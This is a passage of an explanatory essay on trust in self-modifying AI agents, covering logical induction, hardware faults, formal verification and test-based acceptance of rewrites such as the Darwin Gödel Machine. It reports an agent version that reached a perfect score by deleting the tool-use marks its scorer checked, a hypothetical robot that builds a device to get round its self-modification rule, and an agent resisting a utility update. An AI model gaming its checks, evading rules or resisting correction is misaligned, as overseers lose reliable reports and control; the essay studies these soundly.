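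The criterion also gives sensible prices when there is no pattern to find. If no efficient method can predict distant digits of π, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. If the price stayed at 15 cents, a trader could sell a share every day and make an average of 5 cents on each.

### What an inductor believes about itself

A reasoner that meets the criterion, called a logical inductor, can hold beliefs about its own prices without contradiction. For each day *n*, there is a sentence that means "the price of this sentence on day *n* is below 80 cents". As *n* grows, the day-*n* prices of these sentences approach 80 cents, so closely that no efficient trader can tell which side they will fall on. Christiano and colleagues treated the 30% sentence similarly, but their probabilities came without an algorithm, whereas a computer can calculate a logical inductor's prices.

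An inductor also learns to trust the theory it reasons about, within limits. Suppose the theory is consistent, and take any computable function f, such as f(*n*) = 10^*n*. The inductor's confidence on day *n* that the theory has no proof of a contradiction with f(*n*) or fewer symbols approaches 100% as *n* grows. The inductor never becomes certain that the theory is consistent for proofs of every length, and the price of that sentence stays away from both $0 and $1. An inductor can learn to trust a stronger theory in the same way, so one that reasons about Peano arithmetic can come to trust ZFC for proofs of any given length.

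This is close to what a parent with limited time needs, because its successors will only read proofs of limited length. But the parent learns only that the theory has no short proof of a contradiction, and even a consistent theory may prove something false about the soil.

Logical inductors also come to trust their future beliefs more than their present ones. Suppose the robot gives a probability of 0.4 to the claim that a new program never swaps two actions, and then learns that after another week of thinking it will give the claim 0.9. A robot that trusts its later judgement should raise its probability now. Logical induction is therefore an attractive basis for trusting a successor that thinks for longer. But the result concerns the later probabilities of the same inductor, and a rewrite may install a different way of reasoning. The guarantee also holds only in the long run, so the robot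 might trust its later self too little when it has to decide.

### Why logical induction is too slow

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by describing an algorithm. It lists all the efficient traders and adds one each day to a single large trader. It stops each trader from losing more than a set budget and gives less weight to traders further down the list.

The algorithm then looks for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 1/2^*n* dollars on day *n*, however the sentences turn out. Such prices exist because trades change continuously with price, so a trader that buys at a low price and sells at a high one does neither at some price in between. The combined trader can never gain more than $1 in total, because 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on never add up to more than 1. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, so no efficient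 trader can exploit it.

To find these prices, the algorithm tries one possible list of prices after another, testing each against every assignment of true and false to the traded sentences. With 400 separate sentences there are 2^400 assignments, so even one test would be infeasible, and the number of traders keeps growing.

Even a faster algorithm would leave us uncertain about when to rely on the prices. No logical inductor can have a computable rule that gives, for every provable sentence and every margin, a day after which the price stays within that margin of $1. With such a rule, we could find out whether any sentence is provable. We would search for a proof while checking prices after the days given for smaller and smaller margins. If the sentence is provable, the search eventually finds a proof. If it is not, its price settles below $1, so we eventually find a price outside the margin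 after the given day. This would decide provability, which no algorithm can do in a theory that can represent computable functions.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a later and shorter presentation, adds that the polynomial limit on the traders' time is not crucial to the definition. A designer could in principle require only that the prices withstand a smaller class of simpler traders. The prices might then take less computation, but they could fail to reflect patterns that only the excluded traders would have detected.

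Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", and note that it does not make decisions, including decisions about what to think about. Even with a fast inductor, the robot would need another method to decide whether to spend its next 10 seconds on the pump routine, the risk of a failed installation or watering the plants.

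## Allowing for hardware that can fail or be altered

All of the robot's reasoning runs on its processor, which can overheat, lose power or get wet like anything else in the greenhouse. If that happens, a proof about the robot's program may no longer apply.

### One standard for everything the robot can change

In 2013, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff proposed that an agent should judge its own transistors as it judges any other object. A transistor in the robot's controller matters because it switches the pump that waters the seedlings. The robot should decide whether to replace the transistor the same way it decides whether to move a tray, by considering the effects on the seedlings.

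Designers might want a stricter rule for internal changes, but such a rule can be hard to apply to hardware. Suppose the robot may alter its own code only with a proof that the new program does at least as well as the old one, but may take any other action it expects to save at least 60% of the seedlings. It is unclear which rule covers buying a new processor. Ordering the part is an ordinary purchase and plugging it in is an ordinary arm movement, but afterwards the robot thinks with different hardware.

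The robot can also get around the strict rule. Suppose it expects a certain program to save 70% of the seedlings but cannot prove that the program is better than its present one. The rule forbids the robot to load the program itself, but the robot may build a small device that plugs into its programming port and loads the program, because building the device is an external action and 70% is above the limit. The robot need not intend to evade the rule, since an ordinary search for actions that pass the test can find this one. Swapping the rules doesn't help, because the robot could then use the weaker internal rule to install a program that ignores the strict external one.

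A single standard also covers changes that nobody would call rewrites. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer, which changes its later behavior. The seedling robot risks the same kind of damage when it parks under a dripping tray.

The owner can still protect parts of the robot physically, for example by keeping the proof checker in memory that the processor cannot write to. But the memory chip is also an object in the greenhouse, and a robot with a screwdriver might be able to remove or replace it.

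### Goals that a proof does not exclude

Even if the parent applies one standard to everything, it may prove less about a successor than it wants. Suppose it proves that the successor acts only when at least 60% of the seedlings will survive. A successor with no other goal can meet this condition, but so can one that also requires the mint on the windowsill to get some water before it will act. Whenever the second successor acts, at least 60% of the seedlings will survive, so the parent's proof works equally well for both.

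The extra goal could be anything compatible with the original one, including keeping the owner away from the off switch. Comparing a successor with a fallback also allows extra goals. If the fallback is to wait, which saves 28% of the seedlings, a successor that saves 60% and pours the remaining water on the mint passes, although it could have saved more seedlings. A parent that insisted on the best possible result for the seedlings would reject that successor, but it would not reject one whose extra goal did not reduce the number saved.

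The developers of seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and the processor), warn that a formal proof establishes exactly what someone stated, which may not be what they meant. They did prove that the kernel's binary code implements the behaviour in its specification "and nothing more", which was possible because they know everything the kernel is supposed to do. A parent cannot list everything its successor should do if the successor is meant to think of things the parent would not. For a modest rewrite, the parent might instead prove that the part of the code that evaluates outcomes is unchanged and that no other part chooses actions.

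### When the agent's boundary breaks down

Fallenstein and Soares allow for damage and interference with one extra term. If action *a* leaves the agent with the new policy π′, its expected utility is

EU(*o*, *a*) = P′(∗) × EU′∗ + Σ P′(*o′*) × EU′(*o′*, π′(*o′*))

The sum covers the normal case, in which the agent makes some observation *o′* and takes the action that π′ assigns to it. The star stands for a breakdown of the boundary between agent and environment, after which the sum no longer describes the agent's next step. For example, damp may have changed the robot's memory, or somebody may have taken the robot apart. P′(∗) is the probability of a breakdown, and EU′∗ is the expected utility if one happens.

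Suppose a rewrite is worth 0.8 if the robot runs normally afterwards and 0.2 if the boundary breaks down, and the fallback is worth 0.79.

| Probability of breakdown | Value of the rewrite | Better than the fallback? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.794 | Yes |
| 0.02 | 0.02 × 0.2 + 0.98 × 0.8 = 0.788 | No |

The two are equal when the probability is 1/60, or about 0.0167. As with the failure rate of the register writer, the robot cannot work out by logic alone whether the probability is above or below 1/60, so somebody has to measure it, which is not easy. If the true probability is 0.02, there is a 40% chance that a hundred trial installations will produce at most one breakdown, which would suggest a probability below 1/60.

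The value of 0.2 for a breakdown is just as uncertain. With a breakdown probability of 0.02, the rewrite would be worth the same as the fallback if a breakdown were worth 0.3. The formula uses a single number for everything that might follow a breakdown, so whoever supplies it has to consider very different cases. For example, the robot might stop moving, which would leave the owner time to water the plants by hand, or it might jam with the pump on and drown the plants.

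### Why logic fits a memory cell better than soil

A working memory cell holds either 0 or 1, unlike soil, which can be slightly damp. The cell's voltage varies a little, but the circuits that read it treat any voltage in one range as 0 and any in another as 1. Each logic gate then outputs a clean voltage, so small errors do not accumulate across steps. A sentence such as "this cell holds 1" is therefore almost always plainly true or false, and one can reason through millions of such sentences in sequence and still trust the conclusion.

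Keeping the two states apart takes energy. Heat makes the particles in a circuit jostle, and now and then a jolt is strong enough to push a cell from one state to the other. An energy barrier between the states makes this rarer. *Power dissipation in spintronic devices* gives the relation between the height E of the barrier and the probability p of an error:

p = e^(−E/kT), so E = kT ln(1/p)

Here T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, kT is about 4 × 10^−21 joules. Suppose a memory has a billion cells, and each has a billion chances per second to flip.

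| Chance of a flip per opportunity | Barrier needed | Flips in the whole memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10^9 | 21 kT | A billion per second |
| 1 in 10^20 | 46 kT | One every 100 seconds |
| 1 in 10^30 | 69 kT | One every 32,000 years |

Each additional 2.3 kT of barrier height makes errors ten times rarer, so high reliability takes fairly little energy, but no finite barrier eliminates errors entirely. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that reliable storage would ideally take between 4 × 10^−20 and 4 × 10^−19 joules, which is in line with the barriers in the table. CMOS is the technology used in nearly all processors.

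A switch that lowers its barrier at the right moment can lose much less than the barrier's energy as heat, but this requires complicated and precisely timed control. For a practical switch, *Energy dissipation and error probability in fault-tolerant binary switching* (2012) puts the minimum loss at about 2kT ln(1/p), which is 138 kT for the last row of the table.

Real chips use far more energy. According to *Evolutionary design of thermodynamic logic gates and their heat emission* (2026), CMOS hardware loses between 10,000 and 1,000,000 kT in a simple logic operation. Ho and colleagues explain that much of this goes into charging the wires between transistors. Circuits designed to recover some of the energy still move thousands of kT at each logic node, according to *Classical Reversible Computation by Quantum Coherence* (Loss, 2026).

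A robot saving its battery for the pump may therefore consider a setting that makes its processor use less energy. If the setting halved the barrier from 46 kT to 23 kT, the chance of a flip would rise from 1 in 10^20 to 1 in 10^10. The memory in the example would then have a hundred million flips a second, even though the program would be unchanged and every proof about it would still be valid.

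Faults can also have causes other than heat. A cosmic ray can change a memory cell, a chip may run outside the temperature range it was built for, and a designer may have connected the wrong wires. A fault in the verifier is especially serious because one flipped bit could turn "invalid" into "valid" and let a bad rewrite through, even if the theory is sound. The robot could run the check on three processors and take the majority verdict. If each is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. But three processors in the same damp box are not independent, and the component that counts their votes can also fail.

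### When the option of self-modification is harmless

An agent whose hardware works perfectly can still damage itself by choice. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent that can all change their own policy or utility function at any step but evaluate the future differently.

Suppose the robot can load the program that counts dead seedlings as living. Its present program keeps 0.9 of the seedlings alive every week. The miscounting program scores every tray as perfect and so never waters, which leaves 0.2 of them alive from next week on. Each week counts half as much as the week before, so a steady 0.9 is worth 0.9 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 1.8.

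| Agent | Utility function it uses for the future | Program it expects to act in the future | Value of no change | Value of the miscounting program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | The present one | 1.8 | 2 |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Realistic | The present one | The one it will have then | 1.8 | 1.1 |

The hedonistic robot loads the program, because it will then give every week a perfect score. Everitt and colleagues prove that changing to a utility function that is always 1 is optimal for any hedonistic agent. The robot would load the program even if it correctly predicted its own later behaviour, because the later utility function would still be 1 whatever the robot did.

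The ignorant robot expects to keep watering no matter which program it loads, so it is indifferent between them and may load the bad one by accident. Everitt and colleagues remark that agents designed with a dualistic view of the world are typically ignorant in this sense. An agent can avoid this mistake by judging its transistors as it judges other objects.

The realistic robot counts 0.9 for this week and 0.2 for every week after that, which comes to 1.1, so it keeps its program. By the main theorem, if such an agent's first policy is optimal by the realistic standard, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally in the situations that actually arise. The agent may still modify itself, for example to compute faster, but only in ways that do not lower its expected utility by its original standard, so the designers do not need to punish self-modification.

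The theorem assumes that the agent knows how each action will change it, so it does not cover a rover that has never learned that rocks can break computers. The theorem also assumes that what the agent observes depends on its outward actions and not on its internal changes. Everitt and colleagues call this reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity. A new processor that runs hot enough to dry the soil violates this assumption, as does a loose connection that changes the moisture readings whenever the robot loads a program.

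"Harmless" also means harmless by the agent's present utility function, which may be wrong. If the owner forgets to include the basil in that function, a realistic robot will resist an update that adds it, because the updated robot would spend less water on the other seedlings. The robot may still tamper with its inputs, since the theorem only covers changes to the agent itself.

### What Intel proved about a processor

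Engineers have to establish the hardware's integrity separately, and they have used formal proof to do so on a large scale. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) describes the verification of the execution cluster, the part of each processor core that carries out its calculations. The cluster handles more than 2,700 different microinstructions, the small steps into which a processor breaks a program's instructions. The verification took about twenty person-years.

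Testing could not have covered every case. A single instruction that combines two 80-bit numbers has 2^160 possible inputs. A simulation of the whole chip also runs at only two or three clock cycles per second, compared with 2.66 billion for the finished processor.

Intel's engineers instead used symbolic simulation, which can feed variables into a circuit as well as the zeros and ones of ordinary simulation. An AND gate with inputs *a* and *b* then outputs the formula "*a* and *b*", so a single run covers all four combinations of input values. For each microinstruction, the engineers proved that the circuit writes the specified result if certain constraints hold.

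Some of the constraints are assumptions in the proof about what the rest of the chip sends to the cluster. The engineers turned these assumptions into automatic checks, ran them during simulations of the whole chip, and corrected the assumptions that turned out to be wrong or too restrictive. A self-modifying agent could likewise test its axioms about the world by watching for observations that contradict them.

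The first chips still contained three bugs from this cluster, fewer than from any other, and whole-chip testing found two more. Kaivola and colleagues trace three of the five to incorrect specifications and two to verification that was not finished in time. In one case, the cluster correctly followed its protocol for communicating with the memory unit, but the protocol led to the wrong kind of error signal.

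In 2018, researchers disclosed the Spectre and Meltdown vulnerabilities, which let programs read data they should not have access to. Intel then looked for leaks in its own designs. Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021) report that a new use of symbolic simulation uncovered previously unknown potential data leakages in the execution cluster. The earlier proofs that the cluster computes correct results had not ruled these out, because a circuit can compute every result correctly and still leak data.

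All these proofs concern a logical description of the circuit. Kaivola and colleagues point out that engineers cannot always model every electrical and physical effect in advance, so the chip may behave differently from the description. Intel therefore keeps testing after the first chips arrive.

### The physical assumptions behind verified software

Proofs about software assume that the hardware works correctly. In *seL4*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues proved that about 8,700 lines of C code implement the kernel's specification. They assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the boot code and 600 lines of assembly code were correct.

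The list has shrunk since then. On some types of processor, an automatic tool now proves that the compiler translated the kernel correctly, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the remaining assumptions, including the correctness of about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors and 1,200 lines of start-up code. The proofs also assume that the hardware works as the formal model predicts, is used within its operating conditions, and has not been tampered with.

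The proof also assumes that the machine has no devices that write to memory directly, without going through the processor, or that any such devices behave properly. Network cards often write this way. Like the seedling robot's cable, such a device provides an external route to code that the internal rules protect, and it could overwrite the kernel. The drivers for these devices therefore need to be verified separately.

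seL4's developers think that most of the remaining assumptions about software could be eliminated in principle, but that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain. If a cosmic ray changes the memory, for example, the proof's predictions no longer apply. The developers also assume that higher-order logic is consistent and that their proof checker works, but they consider these assumptions much less likely to cause trouble than those about code and hardware. People who use seL4 can worry about the machine and take the logic for granted, which an agent facing the Löbian obstacle cannot do.

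### "Provably safe" AI and machine-written proofs

Some researchers want powerful AI systems to be "provably safe", meaning that before anyone runs a system, its designers must prove that it cannot cause certain harms. A proof covers every possible input, which no amount of testing does. Critics object that nobody can write "harm" as a formula or supply true axioms about the whole world.

The two sides are partly talking about different claims. For the seedling robot, we can prove from the code that the controller's commands respect the ten-minute limit on pumping, but not that the tray will never flood, because a valve may stick open. Proofs about commands are useful, and Intel and the seL4 project have shown that they are possible for large systems. "Provably safe" suggests a proof that the tray will never flood, which also requires knowing how often valves stick.

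The effort required is another obstacle, particularly for proofs about self-modifying agents. After his work with Fallenstein on reflection in HOL, Ramana Kumar and his team tried to build a toy agent in Botworld, a simple simulated world, and prove a theorem about several steps of its self-modification. The agent was to prove its actions safe for κ steps, as in Fallenstein's repair. Kumar called this a massive undertaking in an interview for *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (Creighton, 2019). The team built much of the necessary infrastructure and learned more about what the proof and a prototype would require, but did not produce a working agent.

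Language models can now also write formal proofs, which is part of Amin's case for requiring a proof with every change. A model that makes mistakes can try again until the checker accepts its proof. Intel's five bugs give a rough idea of how much this could help. Two were missed because verification was late, and faster proofs might have caught them. The other three came from incorrect specifications, so proving the circuit correct against those specifications would not have revealed them.

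## Accepting a rewrite on test results instead of a proof

The self-modifying systems that researchers have built rarely prove anything about their rewrites. They run the new version on a set of tasks and compare its score with the old version's. This requires no axioms about the world, but the score is only an estimate from a limited number of tasks, which may not measure what the designers care about.

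### A coding agent that edits its own program

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a system that rewrites its own code and keeps a family tree of the resulting versions. They named it after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but dropped the proofs, because they think most changes to an AI system cannot in practice be proved to help. For example, a test-running tool designed for one set-up may confuse a coding agent in another, even though such a tool seems obviously useful.

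Two parts of the system stay the same throughout a run. One is a frozen language model, meaning that its weights never change. The other is an outer program that chooses which version to modify and stores the results. The agent itself is the Python code around the model, including its prompts, tools and working methods, and this is the part that changes. The first agent had one tool for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. The system then repeats these steps:

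1. The outer program picks a parent from the archive, which holds every working version so far. It favours versions with high scores and few offspring, but every version has some chance.
2. The parent analyses the logs of its own test tasks and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which produces a successor.
4. The successor attempts 10 coding tasks. If it doesn't run or can no longer edit code, the outer program discards it.
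5. Otherwise it attempts 50 more tasks and joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

These numbers are for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems in which the agent has to fix a program so that it passes hidden tests. A version attempts another 140 tasks if it solves more than 40% of its first 60 and ranks among the top two versions.

After 80 rounds with the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best version solved 50% of its tasks, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes included replacing a single string instead of overwriting a whole file, and making several attempts and having a model choose the best.

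Zhang and colleagues ran two controls. In one, only the original agent made modifications, and progress soon levelled off. In the other, the system had no archive and always modified its latest working version, so one bad change made later improvements harder.

They also checked whether the gains depended on the model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the first agent solved 19% of 200 tasks and the best version solved 59.5%. Transfer between benchmarks was less even. The version that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about double the first agent's score. The version that evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20% for the first agent, a gap that chance could easily produce on 200 tasks.

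Two ancestors of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench version scored worse than their parents. A rule that accepted only improvements would have rejected both. The machine can keep such versions because their parents stay in the archive. Keeping worse versions works in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a bad version wastes only computing time. The seedling robot has one tray, and a bad version would kill the plants in it.

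### A perfect score without doing the task

Zhang and colleagues also gave the system a different goal, which was to stop the language model from writing out the results of tools it had never run, as it sometimes did. The agent's code marked each genuine use of a tool in its records, and a hidden scoring program looked for imitations of those marks in the model's own text.

One version reached a perfect score of 2 after two rewrites. It had removed the code that wrote the marks, although its instructions said to leave them alone. The scoring program had nothing left to detect, but the model could still invent results. Another version scored 1.67 with a genuine partial solution, so choosing by score alone would have favoured the version that cheated. Agents cheated this way more often when they could see the scoring code, but hiding that code did not prevent it.

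The seedling robot's miscounting program changed the standard the robot used to judge its results. In this case the agent couldn't change the standard, but it changed the evidence that went into it. Everitt and colleagues' theorem about harmless self-modification doesn't rule this out. The researchers discovered the cheat by examining the code, which gets harder as the number of versions grows.

A benchmark can also be wrong without any cheating. Zhang and colleagues chose SWE-bench Verified because people had filtered it to include only solvable tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because models often failed them. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that at least 59.4% of those 138 had faulty tests that reject correct solutions, which is at least 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole set. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some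 of the problems in training.

These faults probably don't explain the rise from 20% to 50%. Both agents used the same model, so both had the same memory of the training data, and both would usually fail a faulty test. But a system that selects by score for long enough may favour versions that guess what a faulty test will accept over versions that repair the program correctly.

### Successors of the Darwin Gödel Machine

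Later systems differ mainly in what they may change and how they choose a parent. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates a version by how well its descendants perform. For example, a version that solves 40% of its tasks but whose descendants average 55% is a better parent than one that solves 50% but whose descendants average 45%. The machine's designers prove that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true value of this measure could simulate the Gödel machine. A real system has to estimate that value from the descendants produced so far.

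The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a task. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes Dream-RSI, which improves how the system explores by replaying its past discoveries, without changing the coding agent. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) continues the evolutionary approach.

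In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent cannot edit the human-written procedure that generates instructions for its next change. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes agents that can also edit the procedures by which they propose and apply improvements. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits this approach with gains in several domains.

### How many tasks a small gain requires

Suppose one version of an agent solves 50% of all tasks of a certain kind and another solves 52%. We want to run each on enough tasks to detect the difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if they are equally good and an 80% chance of noticing if they are not. The standard formula for the number of tasks per version is

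n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.52 × 0.48) / 0.02² ≈ 9,800

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. The gain is squared in the denominator, so detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many tasks.

With 60 tasks per version, the same standard can detect only gains of about 25 percentage points or more, and with 200 tasks, about 14 points or more. The Darwin Gödel Machine's total gain of 30 points is large enough to detect, but most of the individual steps that led to it are too small. If each seedling counts as one task for the seedling robot, and a tray holds 50 seedlings for a week, testing one program on 9,800 seedlings would take almost four years. The test would need more seedlings, and therefore more time, if seedlings in the same tray tend to live or die together.

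Running both versions on the same tasks reduces the number needed. If the versions get different results on only one task in ten, about 2,000 tasks are enough, because the other nine tenths add no noise to the comparison. But SWE-bench Verified has only 500 tasks. An agent can measure its success on those 500 more precisely by attempting them repeatedly, but it learns little more about how it would do on other tasks.

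### Testing without a fixed stopping point

An agent that watches its results come in will want to stop as soon as the new version looks better, but with an ordinary test this raises the risk of error. If the agent checks a 5% test at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first favourable result, its chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%.

An anytime-valid test stays reliable however often the agent checks the results. One such test works like a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the new version is better. On each task where exactly one of the two versions succeeds, she stakes half her money on the new one at even odds. If the new version is no better than the old one, she can't expect to make money, and her chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The agent can therefore check her money after every task and accept the rewrite once she has $20, with at most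 a 5% risk of accepting a version that is no better. Eight wins in a row are enough, since 1.5⁸ is about 25.6. If she loses one of the first eight bets and wins the other nine of the first ten, she has $19.22, so the agent has to keep testing.

In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) use a statistical certificate in place of the proof that Schmidhuber's machine requires for each update. They also limit the total risk of wrongly accepting a rewrite across the series, because a 5% risk on each test soon adds up. After fourteen independent tests of useless candidates, it is more likely than not that at least one has passed.

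An agent that may rewrite itself forever can spread a total error budget of 0.05 over all its rewrites, for example by giving the *k*-th rewrite a share of 0.05/(1.645*k*²). These shares never add up to more than 0.05, because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is π²/6, or about 1.645. Unlike the robot with ever weaker theories, which ran out of steps after seven rewrites, this agent can keep rewriting itself, but each new test is stricter than the last.

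| Rewrite | Share of the budget | Tasks per version to tell 52% from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.0304 | 11,300 |
| 10th | 0.0003 | 24,800 |
| 1,000th | 0.00000003 | 51,000 |

The last column assumes an ordinary test with the number of tasks fixed in advance, and an anytime-valid test usually needs more. Even the first rewrite needs 11,300 tasks, which is the main obstacle. The number rises slowly after that, and the thousandth rewrite needs less than five times as many as the first.

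### What one certificate covers

Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, applies these methods to a coding agent called SEA. Its language model is frozen, but the agent may change its harness, which includes its prompts, tools, memory and step limits. It may also change how often it adds each of several short strategy instructions, such as "localize and edit early", to its prompt. Separate controllers run the tests and track the error budget.

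To test a new harness, SEA runs the old and new versions on the same tasks with the same random seeds. It calculates a lower limit for the average gain and accepts the change if this limit is above a small negative tolerance. Otherwise it keeps the old harness, possibly indefinitely. SEA gives the *k*th rewrite a share of its error budget proportional to 1/(*k* log²(*k* + 1)). The thousandth rewrite's share is about ten times as large as it would be if shares were proportional to 1/*k*².

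SEA also subtracts a correction because a new version can change the situations it meets. For example, a robot that waters more often will see more wet readings. The correction is the difference between the two versions' distributions of rewards, multiplied by a constant for how strongly the agent's changes affect its surroundings.

If all the assumptions held, the chance of ever accepting a change that lowers the average score by more than the tolerance would be at most the total budget. But the published theorems behind the method assume that the learner doesn't influence its own data, and a self-modifying agent does. Sengupta treats it as an open conjecture that the guarantee still holds for such an agent. The designer also has to choose the constant in the correction, because the agent's own estimate of it would come with no guarantee.

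The experiments provide little evidence about certified rewriting. On 52 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with the model GPT-5.5, SEA solved 34, compared with 29 when Sengupta switched its algorithms off. But the harness test was off in both runs, because one round of it took about 90 minutes. In a separate run with only the harness test on, no change passed, so the agent ran in the same configuration as the one that had solved 29 tasks, yet it solved 36. Chance had produced a gap of seven tasks, larger than the five-task difference between the first two runs. Sengupta points out that the 36 was luck and that every figure comes from a single run.

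A smaller result shows why even an obvious repair is worth testing. About half of the edits that SEA's search proposed could not be applied to the files. The likely cause seemed to be that the model had copied plus and minus signs from a list of changes. A routine to strip out these signs repaired none of the 34 failed edits on which SEA tested it, because most of them depended on text that was no longer in the file.

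### Strict and lenient tests compared

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) compares several acceptance rules, using two language models on two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark. Each agent had 30 chances to change its prompts, memory and working methods, and the researchers repeated each run five times. They used 200 examples to decide on changes and 300 others to measure the results. Their own rule, TRUST, limits the expected proportion of accepted changes that do serious harm. The table gives averages over the six combinations of benchmark and model.

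| Rule | What it limits | Accepted changes that were not improvements | Final gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Nothing, it accepts any higher score | 45.6% | 23.6 |
| PACE | The risk of error in each round separately | 1.1% | 22.4 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, stricter version | The risk of any error in all rounds together | None accepted | 0 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, other version | The risk of any error in all rounds together | 0%, but it accepted only three changes in all runs | 2.8 |
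| TRUST | The proportion of seriously harmful changes among those accepted | 2.8% | 24.8 |

The two rules that limited the risk of even one error were so strict that the agents hardly changed. TRUST avoided this with a much weaker guarantee. Gao and colleagues set it to allow, on average, up to 30% of accepted changes to lower the score by 10 points or more, though the agents did far better than that in practice. The guarantee also depends on a correction for reusing the same 200 examples, because an agent can adapt to them by accident. The designer has to choose the size of this correction.

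The greedy rule's final gain was only 1.2 points below TRUST's, even though nearly half of the changes it accepted were not improvements, because the good changes outweighed the bad ones. Strict certification may not be worth the effort for an agent whose mistakes lower its score by only a few points, but it is worth it if a single mistake can be fatal.

### The case for proofs

Suppose an agent rewrites itself a billion times, and each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of ruining it beyond repair. The chance that it survives them all is (1 − 1/10⁹)^(10⁹), or about 37%, so it has about a 63% chance of being ruined. In practice, testing can't establish that the risk per rewrite is even this low, because we would need about three billion trials without a failure to be 95% confident of it.

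The statistical certificates described above don't solve this problem, because they concern average scores. A rewrite that raises the success rate from 50% to 52% but destroys the robot's controller once in a million runs would almost certainly pass.

Proofs can keep the risk from growing with the number of rewrites. If the same checker approves all billion rewrites and has a one-in-a-million chance of being faulty, the agent takes that risk once. But this holds only for assumptions that all the proofs share. If each rewrite needs a new assumption about the world, such as how a new pump behaves, the risks that those assumptions are false add up as before. The argument for proofs is therefore strongest for a property of the code that every version must keep, such as the robot's ten-minute limit on pumping.

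Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, argues more generally that a safety test based on measured features limits improvement if safe and unsafe rewrites sometimes look alike. To keep the total risk finite, the chance of accepting an unsafe rewrite must fall quickly, for example in proportion to 1/*k*² for the *k*th rewrite. The chance of accepting a good rewrite then falls quickly too, so the expected number of accepted improvements stays finite however long the agent runs. Scrivens argues that a formal verifier can escape this limit by proving that a small enough change to a neural network keeps it within safe bounds. A companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), reports that feature-based tests failed in all 18 configurations tried.

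The proofs need independent checking, and the result seems to depend on how much evidence the test uses. An agent can more easily distinguish safe rewrites from unsafe ones if it runs more tasks for each later rewrite. Gao and colleagues prove, under their assumptions and for a fixed number of rounds, that TRUST will accept nearly every improvement if the samples are large enough. But running more tasks doesn't help the agent detect a danger too rare to appear in any of them.

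### The case against requiring proofs

The 63% figure applies only if nobody can repair the damage. Suppose instead that 1% of rewrites break the agent, but a monitor detects 99% of the failures and restores the previous version. One rewrite in 10,000 then does lasting damage. Over 80 rewrites, as in one run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the risk is about 0.8%. Over 100,000 rewrites, lasting damage is almost certain. Undoing mistakes therefore works well for a moderate number of rewrites, but larger numbers require a much better monitor.

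The monitor also has to keep working after the rewrite. The version that removed the marks from its records disabled the method for detecting its own fault. A saved copy of the old program is useful only if the agent can't alter it, and restoring that copy doesn't undo physical harm such as dead seedlings.

Current systems are far from making a billion rewrites of this kind. A run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench takes about two weeks, and at the rate it produces rewrites, a billion would take nearly half a million years. But the pace may rise if AI systems do more of their own development.

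Critics of the proof-based approach also point out that people predict themselves and others fairly well without formal proofs, so a machine might too. Defenders reply that people don't make billions of changes to their own brains, and that ordinary human reasoning might not be reliable enough if they did. An agent could also restrict itself to rewrites whose effects it can check directly, much as programmers verify that a loop will end. This works for modest changes, but approving a much more capable successor still requires the general trust that Löb's theorem blocks.

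Another way to avoid the problem of self-trust is to keep the learning procedure fixed. The Darwin Gödel Machine's outer program only compares scores and never evaluates a new version of itself, so the question of whether to trust one doesn't arise. People have to judge from outside whether the procedure is sound, as they do with a proof checker that never changes.

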